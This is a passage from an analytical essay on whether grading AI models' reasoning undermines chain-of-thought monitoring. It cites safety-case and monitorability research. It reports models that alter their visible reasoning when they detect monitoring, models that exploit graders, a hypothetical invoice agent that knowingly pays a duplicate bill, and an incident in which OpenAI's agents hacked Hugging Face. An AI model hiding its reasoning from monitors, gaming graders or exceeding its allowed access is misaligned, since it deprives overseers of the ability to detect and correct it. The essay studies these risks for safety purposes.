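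An answer check would also conflict with MONA, where hacking returned once approval depended on outcomes. A developer may therefore have to choose between protecting the grader from exploitation and removing the incentive for multi-step hacks.

### Reasoning that people want to grade and to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. Penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals can make its misbehaviour harder to detect. This monitoring therefore depends on reasoning that has not been graded in training, whereas the more common form of process supervision grades it.

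The conflict arises in safety cases. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims a developer must be able to make in order to continue safely. The first is that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, and the last is that the developers would detect subversive reasoning. The other two concern tests before deployment and the model's record inside the company. Grading the model's reasoning might support the first claim, because overseers could reject plans they disliked. But it would weaken the last, because the model might stop writing such plans down while still acting on them.

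OpenAI's position on supervising reasoning has shifted as monitoring has become more important. In 2023, it presented process supervision as safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since AI is harder to assess rigorously than aviation or nuclear power. Under the accompanying guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). OpenAI could hold both views consistently, since the earlier work concerned maths solutions and the guidelines concern powerful agents. But a developer who follows the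 guidelines can't use automated graders to supervise an agent's reasoning during training.

*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's disclosure that it accidentally let graders read the chain of thought in some training of its recent models. OpenAI checked whether this had made the reasoning harder to monitor and presented evidence that it had not. Redwood, as an outside reviewer of the evidence, mostly agrees with the analysis. Some exposure to grading may therefore do little harm, but this is only weak evidence about training that deliberately grades reasoning throughout.

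Leaving reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it stays informative either. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which found that the model is much better than its predecessor at controlling its visible reasoning, and sometimes reduces or alters it when its context indicates that someone is monitoring. OpenAI described this as a decline in monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect particular aspects of a model's behaviour. Astra also misbehaved less often than its predecessor on several broader alignment tests, so a system can fail less often while its reasoning becomes a less reliable way to catch the failures that remain.

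Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI have since studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down and how well it can control what it writes, both of which make its visible reasoning less useful to a monitor. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reaches a similar view from its own testing, finding that several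 properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

### Approving actions instead

A defender of process supervision can reply that overseers need only approve actions and the results of subtasks, as in Karnofsky's version and in MONA, and can leave the reasoning for monitors to read. Suppose an invoice agent writes in its notes that a bill looks like a duplicate but that paying it would close the case faster, and then pays it. Penalising the payment discourages the agent from paying duplicates, while penalising the note may only discourage it from mentioning them. OpenAI's guidelines take roughly the first approach. Developers should tune graders to penalise models for exploiting their test environments, but should not let automated graders see the reasoning.

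This resolves the direct conflict, and it seems the best available way to combine approval with monitoring. It also provides two sources of information, the payments and the agent's notes. A grader that judges only payments will miss some bad ones, and training will favour those. But the notes may still reveal them, because nothing has rewarded the agent for leaving out signs of them.

The separation is incomplete, however, because the same model writes the notes and chooses the payments. Approving actions is a form of reinforcement learning, which Pachocki and colleagues found can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers may also need an explanation before they can judge a difficult action. Approval then rewards persuasive explanations. Developers can keep the explanation separate from the reasoning, as Kim and Lee separated their translator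 from their solver, but the overseer then judges text that training has shaped to win approval.

Some tasks require a model to show its reasoning. A maths tutor has to show correct steps and a research assistant has to defend its conclusions, so someone has to grade that text. The developer can leave only the model's private reasoning ungraded, and has to hope that habits learned in the graded text don't spread to it.

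When overseers approve actions alone, they also decide without whatever they could have learned from the reasoning. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a British test in which one model checked another's actions for violations. The monitor missed many more violations when it could also read the full reasoning, and OpenAI's account of the test doesn't explain why. A plausible justification may have led the monitor to dismiss violations it would otherwise have flagged. The article also mentions research in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone didn't show. Reviewers might therefore do better to judge the action first and read the reasoning afterwards, but the test didn't compare the two orders.

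Shorter subtasks leave less room for hidden planning. They might also make failures more consistent, if the link Hägele and colleagues found between longer reasoning and incoherence holds for such tasks. But people then have to make many more decisions, and they see less of the overall plan in each one.

Approving actions therefore still leaves developers reliant on a kind of monitoring that OpenAI expects to weaken. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment, so it at least doesn't assume a new model is as easy to monitor as the last. The company also uses limits that don't depend on what a model writes, such as training frontier models without live internet access. These resemble the invoice company's payment limit, but a capable enough system may find a way around a limit that worked on its predecessors.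 In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI says the incident showed why isolating its models shouldn't be its only safeguard.
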